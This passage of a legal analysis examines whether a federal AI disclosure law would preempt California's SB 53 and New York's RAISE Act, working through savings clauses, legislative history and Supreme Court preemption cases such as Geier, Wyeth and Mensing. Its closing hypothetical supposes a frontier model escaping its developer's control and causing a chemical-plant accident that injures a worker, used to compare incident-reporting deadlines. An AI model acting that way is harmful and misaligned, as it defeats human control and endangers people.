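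The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act are the most likely of these proposals to be silent on preemption. A bill that "does not preempt" stronger state laws might contain a savings clause, or it might not mention the states at all. A state official might be content with either, but only a savings clause gives a judge text to apply. Silence would be riskier for the states under MONITOR than under the test statute because MONITOR, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, is a full licensing regime in which advanced models need approval before release. A licensed developer could argue that a federal agency had already weighed its model's risks and that a state was reopening the decision. Under a law that only requires disclosure, no agency would have made such a decision.

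### How a statute could end up silent

**Negotiators drop the clause.** Jung argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that preempting state AI laws will take bipartisan compromise, even with all three federal branches involved. Such compromise has been scarce. In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to preempt state laws on AI developers' liability, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) warned that a lack of consensus could doom the effort. Bullock recounts that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a preemption bill before Trahan agreed.

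The easiest way to pass a disclosure law might therefore be to say nothing in it about state law. Members of Congress who can't get a preemption clause and those who can't get a savings clause could all vote for a bill with neither, each side hoping the courts would later agree with it. That bill would look much like the test statute.

The clause in section 121 of the June draft would expire after three years, as would the draft's verification regime. If the transparency duties stayed in force, the statute would then be silent on preemption without another vote. California probably wouldn't need to pass SB 53 again. In *Tua v. Carriere* (1886), the Supreme Court held that Louisiana's insolvency law, which a federal bankruptcy act had suspended, took effect again when Congress repealed that act.

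A developer might then argue that Congress's wish for uniformity had outlived the clause, citing the draft's finding that model development requires "uniform Federal oversight". But that finding is in section 121 and would lapse with the rest of it. The Supreme Court also rejected a similar argument in *Puerto Rico Department of Consumer Affairs v. Isla Petroleum Corp.* (1988), the older case that Justice Thomas quoted in *Hencely*. Federal oil price controls had ended in 1981, and when Puerto Rico later regulated gasoline profits, oil companies said that Congress had meant to leave the market free. The Court required enacted text, writing that "unenacted approvals, beliefs, and desires are not laws".

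*Isla Petroleum* wouldn't protect every state duty after section 121 expired. The federal controls in that case were gone, but here the federal disclosure duties would remain, and a state law could still conflict with one of them. The developer would have to base its preemption argument on that specific duty, because the general argument for uniformity would have expired with section 121.

**The clause doesn't cover the duty.** Even if "new" covers existing laws, section 9 doesn't cover every state duty. SB 53's whistleblower protection restricts how an employer treats an employee, and an employee's report to the state attorney general is not a disclosure "by a developer". California's rule that a developer must comply with its own framework is also not obviously a disclosure, audit or reporting rule. The developer could reply that California can't enforce compliance with a document the state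 can no longer require, which is reasonable if the state duty applies only to frameworks written under SB 53. Section 9 probably covers much of the ban on false statements, because the ban imposes an obligation "with respect to" disclosure even though it doesn't require a company to disclose anything.

A state duty in one of these gaps is safer than it would be under a wholly silent statute. The Supreme Court reasoned in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), a case about cigarette warnings, that when Congress defines how far a statute preempts, it implies that matters beyond that reach "are not pre-empted". The Court explained in *Freightliner Corp. v. Myrick* (1995) that this was at most an inference and did not rule out implied preemption. California could still use the inference, because a Congress that listed three subjects for displacement and omitted whistleblowers may well have meant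 to leave whistleblower laws alone.

### What the 99–1 vote proves

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. If Congress later passed a disclosure law that was silent on preemption, California would surely cite that vote as evidence that Congress did not want to displace state law. Despite the margin, the vote is weak evidence about a disclosure law, mostly because the senators were voting on a moratorium in a budget bill.

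As Bullock describes it, the moratorium would have displaced all state AI laws that were not generally applicable and replaced them with essentially nothing. A senator could reject that and still want a national standard to replace the state ones. According to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, the Senate Commerce Committee had made the ten-year moratorium a condition of federal broadband funding because of concerns about the Byrd rule, which keeps provisions unrelated to the budget out of this kind of bill. Unlike an ordinary preemption clause, the Senate version would therefore have let a state keep its AI laws by giving up the money.

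Some opponents objected to preemption partly because there was no federal law to take the states' place. When the White House and its allies revived the idea later in 2025, Republican governors Ron DeSantis and Sarah Huckabee Sanders opposed it, stressing the states' role in protecting consumers in the absence of federal rules, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. That objection is much weaker once Congress has passed such rules. The senators also did not have California's or New York's finished laws before them. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, was still discussing SB 53 and the RAISE Act as bills.

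The Supreme Court has long been wary of reading intent into bills that fail. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* (1990), the federal pension insurer had ordered LTV, a bankrupt steel company, to resume responsibility for pension plans the insurer had terminated. LTV's side relied in part on a later proposal that Congress had not enacted. The Court gave the proposal no weight, writing that congressional inaction "lacks persuasive significance" because "several equally tenable inferences" can be drawn from it, including that members thought existing law already did what the proposal would do.

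*LTV* concerned a proposal made after the statute being interpreted, while the moratorium vote would come before the federal disclosure law. A judge is therefore free to treat the vote as background. But *LTV*'s reasoning still fits this case well, because senators could have opposed the moratorium for its length, its breadth, its link to broadband money or its lack of federal rules. The vote was also the act of only one chamber. If Congress passed a disclosure law after January 3, 2027, when the newly elected members take their seats, the vote would have come from an earlier Congress.

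### What a deleted clause could prove

A clause that Congress removed from the disclosure bill itself would be better evidence. In *Russello v. United States* (1983), the Supreme Court held that when Congress deletes limiting language from a bill before enactment, a court may presume that Congress did not intend the limit. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), Congress had rejected language that would have given the government the result it wanted, and the Court weighed that heavily against the government.

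But the weight of a deletion depends on how it happened, and the Court has also refused to read much into deletions that nobody explained. In *Mead Corp. v. Tilley* (1989), another pension case, one word had disappeared from a bill on its way through Congress. The Court called such changes "mute intermediate legislative maneuvers" and declined to treat this one as decisive.

Suppose the House passes the FRONTIER Act with section 9, and the Senate strikes that section by a recorded vote after a debate about keeping state laws in force. The House accepts the change and the President signs the bill. A developer could hardly argue that Congress wanted a single national rulebook, because Congress had just removed the provision that would have created one. A field preemption argument would be close to hopeless, and an obstacle argument based only on uniformity would be very weak.

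However, deleting Section 9 would not protect every state duty. Section 9 would displace state obligations whether or not they conflicted with federal law. By striking it, Congress would show that it did not want to displace all of them, but not that it would let a state defeat a federal provision. For example, if a state ordered a developer to publish details that the developer had given the Under Secretary in confidence, the developer could still argue obstacle preemption based on the federal confidentiality rules.

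Suppose instead that section 9 disappears overnight from a long negotiated package, with no vote and no explanation. California's inference would be much weaker, because the negotiators might have removed the clause for many reasons, including a belief that the courts would displace conflicting state laws anyway. If a savings clause disappeared the same night, the developer could draw the opposite inference from that deletion. A careful judge would probably set both inferences aside, and a judge who distrusts legislative history might not consider either deletion at all.

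### Wording that limits implied preemption

If Congress wanted to protect state duties, it would have to do more than add a savings clause that preserves state law without mentioning conflicts, because courts have often read such clauses narrowly. In *Geier*, the Supreme Court held that a savings clause does not prevent ordinary conflict preemption. In *Locke*, the oil tanker case, it declined to give savings clauses broad effect where that would upset a careful federal scheme.

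Although the Clean Water Act preserved the states' rights over their waters, the Supreme Court held in *International Paper Co. v. Ouellette* (1987) that Vermont landowners could not use Vermont's nuisance law to sue over pollution from a paper mill across Lake Champlain in New York. That would have let one state override the permit system for a source in another. The landowners could still sue under New York's nuisance law. A developer based in Texas might try the same argument against California, but it would be harder to make under the test statute, which has no permits and gives no single state the job of regulating each developer.

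The Controlled Substances Act, the main federal drug law, has a more specific clause. It provides that Congress did not intend to occupy the field to the exclusion of state law unless there is a "positive conflict" between the two, "so that the two cannot consistently stand together". Those words seem to describe impossibility and leave out obstacles, but courts have disagreed about that, mainly in cases on medical marijuana:

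- In *County of San Diego v. San Diego NORML* (2008), a California appeals court held that the clause rules out obstacle preemption. The county therefore had to issue identification cards to patients. The court added that the cards would not be a significant obstacle anyway.
- In *Emerald Steel Fabricators v. Bureau of Labor and Industries* (2010), Oregon's highest court applied the obstacle test despite the clause. It held that federal law preempted the state's authorization of medical marijuana use, so an employer did not have to accommodate an employee who relied on it.

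The Oregon court took its approach from *Wyeth*, where the Supreme Court considered an obstacle argument and rejected it on the merits, even though the federal drug labeling law has similar wording, a "direct and positive conflict". A federal court is therefore more likely to adopt the Oregon reading. If Congress copied the "positive conflict" clause into an AI statute, California would have a good argument that the clause ruled out obstacle preemption, but it might not win.

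Congress can also invite obstacle arguments. One section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 preserves state laws unless they are inconsistent with "any of the purposes" of the Act. In *California Federal Savings & Loan Association v. Guerra* (1987), the Court applied that section and upheld a California law on pregnancy leave, but only after asking whether the law would frustrate federal purposes. In an AI disclosure law, the same wording would let developers argue in almost every case that a state duty conflicts with the law's purposes.

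The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the 1999 federal financial privacy law, comes closer to what a state would want. It displaces inconsistent state laws, but it doesn't treat a state law as inconsistent just because that law protects people more, and it lets a federal agency decide whether the protection is greater. A similar provision would suit Trahan's November revisions, and an agency ruling could resolve some of the uncertainty about which rules are stronger.

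A drafter who wanted to eliminate the obstacle argument should probably name it in the statute. The clause might provide that nothing in the Act, or in any regulation under it, preempts a state law unless a developer cannot comply with both federal and state law, and that requiring fuller or earlier disclosure is not a conflict. The clause mentions regulations because a valid federal regulation can preempt state law, as a statute can. Otherwise, the Under Secretary might set a maximum for what developers must publish, and a developer could claim that this regulation, rather than the Act, had displaced California's requirements.

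## The leading cases: Geier, Wyeth and Williamson

Unless Congress writes such a clause, a judge will have to decide whether a state duty obstructs a federal purpose, relying mostly on three Supreme Court decisions about an airbag, an anti-nausea drug and a seat belt. In each case, an injured person or a bereaved family sued a manufacturer, which answered that it had complied with federal safety rules. The manufacturer won in the first case and lost in the other two.

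### Geier: a choice that regulators wanted to protect

In January 1992 Alexis Geier drove a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree in the District of Columbia. She was wearing her seat belt but was seriously injured. She and her parents sued Honda under the District's tort law, the mostly judge-made law under which injured people claim compensation. They argued that Honda had been negligent in leaving out a driver's airbag.

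Honda had complied with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208, which the Department of Transportation had amended in 1984 to phase in passive restraints. These protect people in a crash without their having to do anything. Each manufacturer had to fit them to at least 10% of its cars for the 1987 model year, 25% for 1988 and 40% for 1989, and to every car it built from September 1989. It could choose the device, such as an airbag or an automatic seat belt. To encourage alternatives to belts, the department counted a car with a driver's airbag as one and a half cars toward the quota. Geier's Accord was one of the many 1987 cars that lawfully had no passive restraint.

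The department had considered requiring airbags in every car and had decided against it. In the Department of Justice's *Geier v. American Honda*, a brief supporting Honda, government lawyers set out the department's reasons from 1984:

- Some people distrusted airbags, and if every car had one, owners might disable them.
- Airbags were much less effective for people who didn't wear seat belts, as many then did not.
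- An airbag was expensive to replace after it had inflated, so some owners might drive on with no automatic protection.
- Manufacturers had done little work on airbags for small cars, where an inflating bag could injure unbelted occupants, particularly children.

Letting manufacturers use different devices would give buyers a choice and show which device worked better. The department had once promoted an ignition interlock, which in effect forced people to buckle up, but the measure failed because the public strongly resisted it.

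The trial court held that the federal car safety statute expressly preempted Geier's claim. The court of appeals also ruled for Honda, but it reasoned that the claim was an obstacle to the federal standard. The Supreme Court agreed with the court of appeals, 5 to 4, in an opinion by Justice Stephen Breyer, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2022) recounted.

In *Geier et al. v. American Honda Motor Co., Inc., et al* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court majority first had to reconcile two provisions of the statute. One barred states from having any "safety standard" that was not identical to the federal standard on the same aspect of performance. The other, a savings clause, provided that compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law". According to the official summary of the decision, the majority read the first provision to cover only state statutes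 and regulations, because the savings clause would have had very little effect if that provision had also covered tort suits.

That meant Geier's claim survived express preemption, but the savings clause did not protect it from ordinary conflict preemption. The majority read "does not exempt" as ruling out the defense that a company wins automatically by showing it met the federal standard. An injured person could still argue that a manufacturer should have exceeded a federal minimum. But the majority saw nothing in the clause to suggest that Congress wanted to save suits that actually conflicted with a federal standard.

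The Court then found such a conflict. If the District's law required an airbag in Geier's car, it required one in every similar car, and manufacturers would have had to fit airbags instead of other devices. That would have defeated both the mix of devices the department wanted and its gradual schedule, which called for passive restraints in only a tenth of that year's cars.

Because the subject was technical and the regulatory history long and complicated, the Court gave "some weight", though not decisive weight, to the department's view that suits like Geier's would interfere with the standard. The majority also refused to require a formal statement from the department that it intended to displace state law. A developer would need that part of the decision to argue that a silent federal statute preempts state duties. As Adkins and colleagues note, the majority reached its result without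 mentioning the presumption against preemption.

Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, pointed out that Congress had defined federal car safety standards as minimum standards and that its stated purpose was to reduce deaths and injuries, which airbags would do. The department had set no upper limit on airbags and would have welcomed faster adoption. Stevens also objected that the majority had pieced together the federal objective from regulatory history and the government's position in the litigation. The majority replied that the department had no reason to cap airbags, because manufacturers had planned to install hardly any.

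That reply does not fully answer Stevens. If the danger was too few airbags, a state duty to install them would seem to help. The majority's better argument was that forcing airbags on everyone at once risked a backlash. Without the 1984 record of that fear, it is hard to see how Honda could have won.

### Wyeth: a label that a company could have strengthened

Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic in April 2000 with a migraine. A physician assistant gave her Phenergan, Wyeth's anti-nausea drug, by "IV push", injecting it directly into a vein. The drug got into an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her right hand and then her forearm. Using an IV drip almost eliminates this risk, because the saline will not flow properly if the needle is in the wrong place.

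Phenergan's label warned that injection into an artery could lead to gangrene and amputation, but it did not tell clinicians to use a drip instead of a push. A Vermont jury found the warning inadequate and awarded Levine $7.4 million, which the court reduced to account for an earlier settlement with the clinic. Wyeth appealed on the ground that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the label. The agency first approved it in 1955. When it approved a revision in 1998, it instructed that the printed label "must be identical" to the approved text.

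In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), six U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled for Levine. Four joined Justice Stevens's majority opinion, and Justice Clarence Thomas agreed only with the result because he rejects obstacle preemption altogether.

**Impossibility.** Wyeth argued that it could not have added the warning Vermont required without breaking federal law. A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's approval to change a label, but an FDA regulation let a company add or strengthen a warning as soon as it filed its application. Wyeth replied that this exception applied only to warnings based on newly acquired information. The Court noted that the FDA counted a new analysis of old data as new information, and Levine had shown at least 20 earlier cases in which Phenergan injections led to gangrene and amputation. Wyeth could have analyzed those cases and strengthened its warning.

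The FDA could still have rejected the new warning afterwards, but the Court held that this possibility was not enough for preemption without "clear evidence" that the agency would have done so. Wyeth had no such evidence and had never given the agency an analysis of the specific dangers of IV push. It had proposed new wording in 1988, and the FDA told it in 1996 to keep the old text, but the government later conceded that officials seemed to have rejected the change for formatting reasons.

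Wyeth also argued that state lawsuits were an obstacle to Congress's purposes. It said Congress had entrusted drug labels to an expert agency, the FDA, which had weighed the risks and benefits, so a jury could not demand more than the FDA had. The majority found no support for this in what Congress had done. Congress had never given injured patients a federal right to damages, and when it considered one in 1933, witnesses told it that state law already provided a remedy. In 1976 it expressly preempted some state requirements for medical devices but enacted nothing similar for prescription drugs. The majority called Congress's silence, "coupled with its certain awareness" of state lawsuits, powerful evidence that it did not mean FDA oversight to be the only protection.

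Wyeth relied heavily on a 2006 FDA statement in the preamble to a regulation on the format of drug labels. A preamble explains a rule but is not part of it. This one asserted that federal labeling requirements were a ceiling and that suits like Levine's threatened the agency's role. The Court gave the statement no weight. A regulation with the force of law can preempt state law, but Wyeth had only the agency's opinion about preemption, and the weight of such an opinion depends on how thorough, consistent and persuasive it is.

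The FDA's opinion failed on each count. When the agency proposed the regulation in 2000, it told the public that the rule would not preempt state law. It then announced the opposite in the final version without letting the states comment. As late as 1998, it had described its labeling standards as minimums that states could add to. It never explained how decades of state lawsuits had interfered with its work.

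Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Antonin Scalia, thought *Geier* should have decided the case for Wyeth. In his view, the FDA had let doctors choose among approved ways to give the drug, including IV push, just as the Department of Transportation had let carmakers choose among restraints. He also disputed the majority's account of the facts. In 1975, FDA officials had proposed that clinicians stop giving Phenergan with a syringe system used only for IV push. An advisory committee studied the method the next year and recommended an additional warning but not a ban. In 1987, the FDA ordered new label text and cited medical research on such injections.

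The majority relied on the Vermont courts' finding that the FDA had given only passing attention to the choice between IV push and IV drip. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether federal officials had deliberately decided against a stronger warning. If the record had clearly shown that they had, the case would have been much more like *Geier*, though Wyeth would still have had to address the evidence of what Congress wanted.

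Breyer, who had written *Geier*, joined the majority in *Wyeth* but added a short concurrence. He noted that the FDA could study when state lawsuits help and when they hinder, and could put its conclusions into specific regulations, including ones that make a label's warnings a ceiling. Such regulations might well preempt state law.

### Williamson: the same standard, a different reason

Two years later the Court returned to Standard 208. In 2002 another vehicle hit the Williamson family's 1993 Mazda minivan head-on. Thanh Williamson, whose rear aisle seat had only a lap belt, died, while family members wearing lap-and-shoulder belts survived. The family sued Mazda for not fitting a lap-and-shoulder belt in her seat.

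The 1989 version of the standard required lap-and-shoulder belts for rear seats next to the doors. For the other rear seats, including Williamson's, manufacturers could install either lap belts or lap-and-shoulder belts. The case clearly resembled *Geier*. The statute and its savings clause were the same, and the family's suit would again have taken away a choice that the department had given manufacturers. The California courts therefore dismissed the claim.

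The Supreme Court reversed 8 to 0, with Justice Elena Kagan not taking part, according to SCOTUSblog's *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc*. Breyer again wrote the Court's opinion, *Williamson v. Mazda Motor*, in which he accepted that the suit would restrict the manufacturer's choice but concluded that preserving this choice was "not a significant objective of the federal regulation".

The justices based that conclusion on why the department had allowed the choice. In 1984 it had feared a backlash against airbags and wanted to give manufacturers time to make them safer. In 1989 it had no such fears about shoulder belts. It thought lap-and-shoulder belts were safer but, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2011) explained, did not think the benefit in those seats justified the expense of requiring them. It also saw that a shoulder belt might get in the way of people climbing past an aisle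 seat, but left manufacturers to find a solution.

The Court held that cost was not a good enough reason for preemption. It reasoned that most safety rules reflect some judgment about cost, and if every such judgment prevented states from requiring more, nearly every federal minimum would become a maximum. An agency could decide that going further would cost so much that states should not require it, but nothing in the 1989 record suggested that this agency had. The justices were also persuaded by the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government in the Supreme Court and told them that the standard did not preempt the suit.

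Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined the opinion and wrote separately to stress that a federal rule does not preempt state law merely because it gives manufacturers options. Some lower courts had read *Geier* to mean that it does. The legal commentary *Fasten Your Seatbelt* (Mondaq, 2011) complained that the Court had "strained to distinguish a nearly identical case". The two standards look alike on paper, but a regulator that leaves a choice open because a mandate might cause people to disable their airbags has a safety reason to oppose a state mandate. A regulator that only finds a mandate too expensive may not object if a state considers the money well spent.

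### When the federal government has made no rule

*Geier* and *Williamson* concerned options that a federal rule left open. A developer might instead argue that Congress or an agency left a subject out of federal law because it wanted nobody to regulate that subject. Two other Supreme Court cases make that argument difficult.

The first case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freightliner Corp. v. Myrick* (1995), concerned tractor-trailers without antilock brakes. Victims of two crashes in Georgia sued the manufacturers. A court had suspended the relevant part of the federal truck-braking standard in 1978, and the regulator had not replaced it. The justices unanimously let the suits proceed. Because federal law required nothing, manufacturers could obey both federal and state law, and the suits obstructed no federal objective. The Court added that the lack of a standard did not result from a federal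 decision to leave antilock brakes unregulated.

A harder case arose seven years later, after an agency had made such a decision. Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a motorboat and was killed by its propeller, and her husband sued the engine's maker for not fitting a propeller guard. In 1990 the Coast Guard had studied guards and decided not to require them. According to Washington University's case summary, *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Illinois Supreme Court held that this informed decision not to act implicitly preempted the claim.

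In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed 9 to 0, as the federal government had urged. The justices accepted that the Coast Guard had deliberately and carefully decided not to require propeller guards. But the Coast Guard had found only that the evidence did not yet justify a national requirement, partly because no single guard suited every boat. It had not decided that boats should be free of guards, and the Court said it would be wrong to treat the agency's decision like a federal regulation forbidding states to require them.

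The engine maker had also argued that boat manufacturers needed uniform rules. The Court answered that a concern for uniformity does not justify displacing state remedies that compensate accident victims and promote safety, the statute's more prominent goal. A Missouri appeals court quoted that passage in 2024 in a case against a railway, according to Go Syfert's *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine*, a database of later citations.

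### The questions a court would ask

Read together, these decisions suggest four questions for a judge who has to decide whether a state duty obstructs a silent federal law:

1. Did the federal lawmaker deliberately leave the regulated company an option?
2. Was keeping that option open a significant objective, or just a by-product of some other judgment, such as one about cost?
3. What evidence from the time the federal law was made shows this?
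4. Does the state duty take the option away?

The company needs a favorable answer to all four questions. The manufacturers in *Myrick* failed on the first, because nobody in the federal government had chosen to leave antilock brakes to them. In *Sprietsma* and *Williamson*, the federal government deliberately left manufacturers the option, but keeping it open was not an objective that state law could frustrate.

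The evidence in *Geier* was unusually good. The department had explained its choice when it issued the standard, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Amendment to FMVSS No. 208* (1984), a regulatory analysis from that July, has a section on the benefits of a gradual introduction. The government's 1999 brief was consistent with those documents. Wyeth had an equally explicit statement, but the FDA made it in 2006, six years after Levine's injury, and it contradicted what the agency had said before. Evidence from the time of the decision is worth much more because officials explaining a choice as they make it have less reason to tailor the explanation to a lawsuit.

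For the last question, a court has to examine what the state requires. The Vermont verdict in *Wyeth* established only that the existing warning was inadequate. It did not dictate new wording, so the company still had several ways to comply. The Court did not decide whether Vermont could have required a label forbidding intravenous use altogether. A state duty that adds something while leaving the federal option usable is safer from preemption than one that makes the option worthless.

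A single state's disclosure rule may make a federal option worthless for the whole country. A carmaker might sell one model in California and another in Texas, but a document that a developer publishes for Californians is available to everybody. If a federal law let developers publish either a full safety report or a short summary, and one state required the full report, the option to publish only the summary would disappear in every state.

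The state duty might still survive. If a committee report said Congress offered summaries because full reports could help attackers find weaknesses, the developer would have an argument close to *Geier*. If the report said the summaries were meant to save companies money, *Williamson* would favor the state. Without any explanation, the judge would not know why Congress offered the option, and the developer would probably lose.

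### Does it matter that Congress, and not an agency, wrote the federal law?

*Geier* and *Williamson* were about rules written by a federal agency. The test statute would come from Congress, which makes the third question harder for a developer to answer. An agency making a rule normally has to publish a proposal, consider comments and explain its decision. In the notice on Standard 208, the agency gave its reasons for rejecting the airbags-only alternative. Congress has no duty to explain a statute, which may come with findings and committee reports or with hardly anything. Members who voted for the same deadline may also have wanted it for different reasons.

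On the other hand, a developer doesn't need an agency's explanation if the statute's text shows the objective it relies on. In *Crosby*, the Burma sanctions case, the Court inferred what Congress wanted largely from the powers and limits in the federal sanctions statute. A purpose found in a statute's text also carries more weight than one in an agency's preamble, because both houses of Congress voted for the text. The provisions that would help a developer most are those that make little sense unless Congress wanted to protect the option they give. The test statute's option to delay model reports on confidential national security deployments might be one, since the text connects the delay to security.

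*Wyeth* is the closest of the three cases to a silent statute, because the majority had to interpret what Congress had left unsaid. California could fairly claim that Congress would know about SB 53 and the RAISE Act when it passed a disclosure law, just as it knew about lawsuits over drugs. But the silence in *Wyeth* had lasted 70 years, through repeated amendments, and in 1976 Congress had expressly preempted state law on medical devices without doing the same for drugs. A new disclosure law would have no such history, so the inference that Congress meant to keep the state duties would be fairly weak at first. It would get stronger if Congress later amended the law and still left those duties alone.

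The test statute would also have its Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks, and a developer could search the record of that rulemaking for a *Geier* argument. The word "minimum" would help the states but would not rule out preemption. As Alito pointed out in his *Wyeth* dissent, the car safety statute also authorized only minimum standards, and Honda won anyway. A developer would need to show that the Under Secretary had considered requiring more disclosure and rejected it for a reason, such as security, that a state requirement would undermine.

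*Wyeth* suggests that a court would give little weight to a mere announcement by the Under Secretary that the federal requirements were a ceiling, particularly if the states had no chance to comment. A newly created office also could not point to a consistent view over many years, as the Department of Transportation could in *Geier*. A ceiling written into the regulation after public comment would threaten state law more, but the states could still argue that Congress had authorized only minimum requirements.

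### Does it matter that the state law is a statute?

The plaintiffs in all three cases sought compensation under state tort law, whereas California and New York have passed statutes that specify in advance what developers must publish and report. The basic preemption test is the same for tort claims and statutes, and the Court applied it to state statutes in *Hines* and *Crosby*. But some of the reasons that helped plaintiffs defeat preemption would not help the two states.

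One difference is that SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't compensate anybody. In *Wyeth* the majority noted that Congress had provided no federal remedy for injured patients, so preemption would have left them without one. The passage on uniformity in *Sprietsma* was also about remedies for accident victims. A company that violates SB 53 or the RAISE Act pays a penalty to the state, and the test statute would have penalties of its own. A developer could therefore argue that displacing the state duties would leave no victim uncompensated, and that its interest in uniform rules deserves more weight than the boat engine maker's did in *Sprietsma*.

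Savings clauses also helped the plaintiffs in *Williamson* and *Sprietsma*. The statutes in both cases expressly preserved common-law liability, which the Court treated as a sign that Congress expected state lawsuits to continue. California and New York could not make this argument if the federal disclosure law had no savings clause.

A state statute can interfere with a federal scheme more directly than one lawsuit does. As the government explained in its *Geier* brief, a legislature or agency prescribes a standard in advance for everybody, while a jury decides whether a particular company should pay a particular person. Under the car safety statute, Congress had displaced nonidentical state standards but left room for many tort suits, a compromise between uniformity and compensation. In practice the difference is smaller, because a company that loses one suit may change every product to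 avoid the next. The *Geier* majority treated the duty Geier claimed as one that would apply to all similar cars.

However, a state with a written statute has some advantages over a tort plaintiff. A judge can compare the state and federal texts to see whether both leave the same choices open. Nobody in *Geier* could be sure what the next jury would demand, but a developer can see from SB 53 that it may choose its own risk thresholds and redact material for security. A state legislature can also fix a conflict by amending the statute, or authorize regulators to accept federal compliance, as both states have done for incident reports.

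Developers probably have a slightly stronger preemption argument against a state statute than against a lawsuit, because there is no sympathetic plaintiff and much of the reasoning about compensation no longer applies. They would still need to show a deliberate federal choice, as Honda did in Geier but Mazda could not in Williamson.

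## Whether a developer can obey both laws

If a developer cannot obey both laws, federal law displaces the state duty whatever Congress was trying to achieve, so the developer does not need a record of federal purposes like the one in Honda. Such cases are rare because a company can usually comply with both laws, even if doing so is expensive.

### Different standards for the same avocado

The usual test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers, Inc. v. Paul* (1963). Federal rules judged the ripeness of South Florida avocados by picking date, size and weight. A 1925 California statute barred the sale of avocados with less than 8% oil. California had rejected some Florida fruit that met the federal standard, and the growers sued to stop the state from applying the statute to their avocados.

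The Court wrote that where obeying both laws is a "physical impossibility", federal law displaces state law and a judge need not ask what Congress intended. Its example was the contradictory 7% and 8% oil limits mentioned earlier, but the actual federal rules set an earliest picking date and no maximum oil content. Growers could leave the fruit on the tree until it passed California's test. The two laws could therefore coexist, even though the Secretary of Agriculture had considered chemical tests of ripeness and rejected them as unreliable.

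The growers also suggested that a federal certificate should protect goods from stricter state rules, but the Court disagreed. It noted that a committee of Florida growers and handlers had drafted the federal ripeness standards and that the Secretary had apparently always adopted them. The Court thought it unreasonable to infer that Congress had let growers take away the states' power to protect consumers. California could make a similar point about frontier AI frameworks, since each developer would write its own under the test statute, subject to federal minimums.

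### When a company needs federal permission

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011), the generic drug manufacturers had less freedom than the avocado growers. Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy developed a severe neurological disorder after taking a generic digestive drug for several years, and they sued the manufacturers under state law for inadequate warnings. Federal law required a generic drug's label to match the brand-name label at all times. According to the FDA, the manufacturers could neither strengthen the label on their own, as the brand-name company in *Wyeth* could, nor send doctors a letter with a new warning. They could only ask the agency to seek a change to both labels.

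The Court held, 5 to 4, that federal law preempted the claims. The majority asked whether a company could "independently" do under federal law what state law required. A request to the FDA might eventually have produced a better label, but state law required the better label itself. Like the test statute, the generic drug law had neither an express preemption clause nor a savings clause for such claims.

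In *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co. v. Bartlett* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court held, again by 5 to 4, that a state cannot save a law that contradicts federal law by arguing that a company could leave the market. A jury had awarded Karen Bartlett more than $21 million after she suffered a catastrophic skin reaction to a generic painkiller. The manufacturer could change neither the drug's composition nor its label, but the court of appeals reasoned that it could have stopped selling the drug. The majority replied that this reasoning would make impossibility preemption "all but meaningless", because a company can nearly always escape contradictory duties by ceasing to act. California therefore could not defend a truly contradictory duty by arguing that a developer could withdraw its model from the state.

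Justice Breyer pointed out in dissent that a company could comply with both laws by withdrawing from the state or paying damages. He would have left companies to argue that the pressure to do so was an obstacle to federal goals. The majority disagreed, and as Adkins and colleagues explain, "impossible" in preemption law now covers more than literal impossibility.

In *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how a company proves that a federal agency would have prevented it from obeying state law. More than 500 people who had taken Merck's osteoporosis drug Fosamax sued over thigh bone fractures. Unlike the generic manufacturers, Merck could add a warning before the FDA reviewed it. Merck argued that the FDA would have rejected the warning, because the agency had refused one about "stress fractures" that the company proposed in 2008.

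The Court held that a judge, not a jury, must decide whether the FDA had ruled the warning out. *Wyeth* had required "clear evidence" of this. In a case like Merck's, the company must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA told the company it would not approve the change. The FDA must also have acted within the authority Congress gave it, for example by issuing a regulation after public comment or formally rejecting a label. All nine justices agreed that a judge should decide the question, but three did not join the opinion. Justice Alito, writing for the three, called "clear evidence" a rhetorical flourish and objected that the majority's summary of the law was skewed.

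*Mensing* and *Albrecht* differ mainly in whether the company needed permission before it acted. If a developer must get federal approval before it tells a state something, it cannot comply independently, so it has a good impossibility argument. If it may report first and a federal agency may object later, it has to show that the agency did object and had the legal authority to do so. Sections 2 to 4 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill do not require a developer to get approval before reporting to a state, and they do not give the Under Secretary a veto. A developer relying on those sections alone would be in a weaker position than Merck was in *Albrecht*.

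### One incident under three laws

Suppose all three laws are in force. At 9:00 a.m. on March 1, a developer discovers that it has lost control of a frontier model and that the model has caused an accident at a chemical plant. One worker is injured and others are in imminent danger. Because someone has been hurt, this is a critical safety incident under state law as well as the test statute.

| Deadline | Law | Recipient |
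|---|---|---|
| March 2, 9:00 a.m. | Test statute | A law enforcement agency with jurisdiction |
| March 2, 9:00 a.m. | SB 53 and RAISE Act | An appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency |
| March 4, 9:00 a.m. | Test statute | The Under Secretary |
| March 4, 9:00 a.m. | RAISE Act | The office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| March 16 | SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services |

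One call to the right police force by 9:00 a.m. on March 2 should satisfy all three 24-hour duties. A call to the fire department alone might satisfy the state laws but not the test statute, which mentions only law enforcement.

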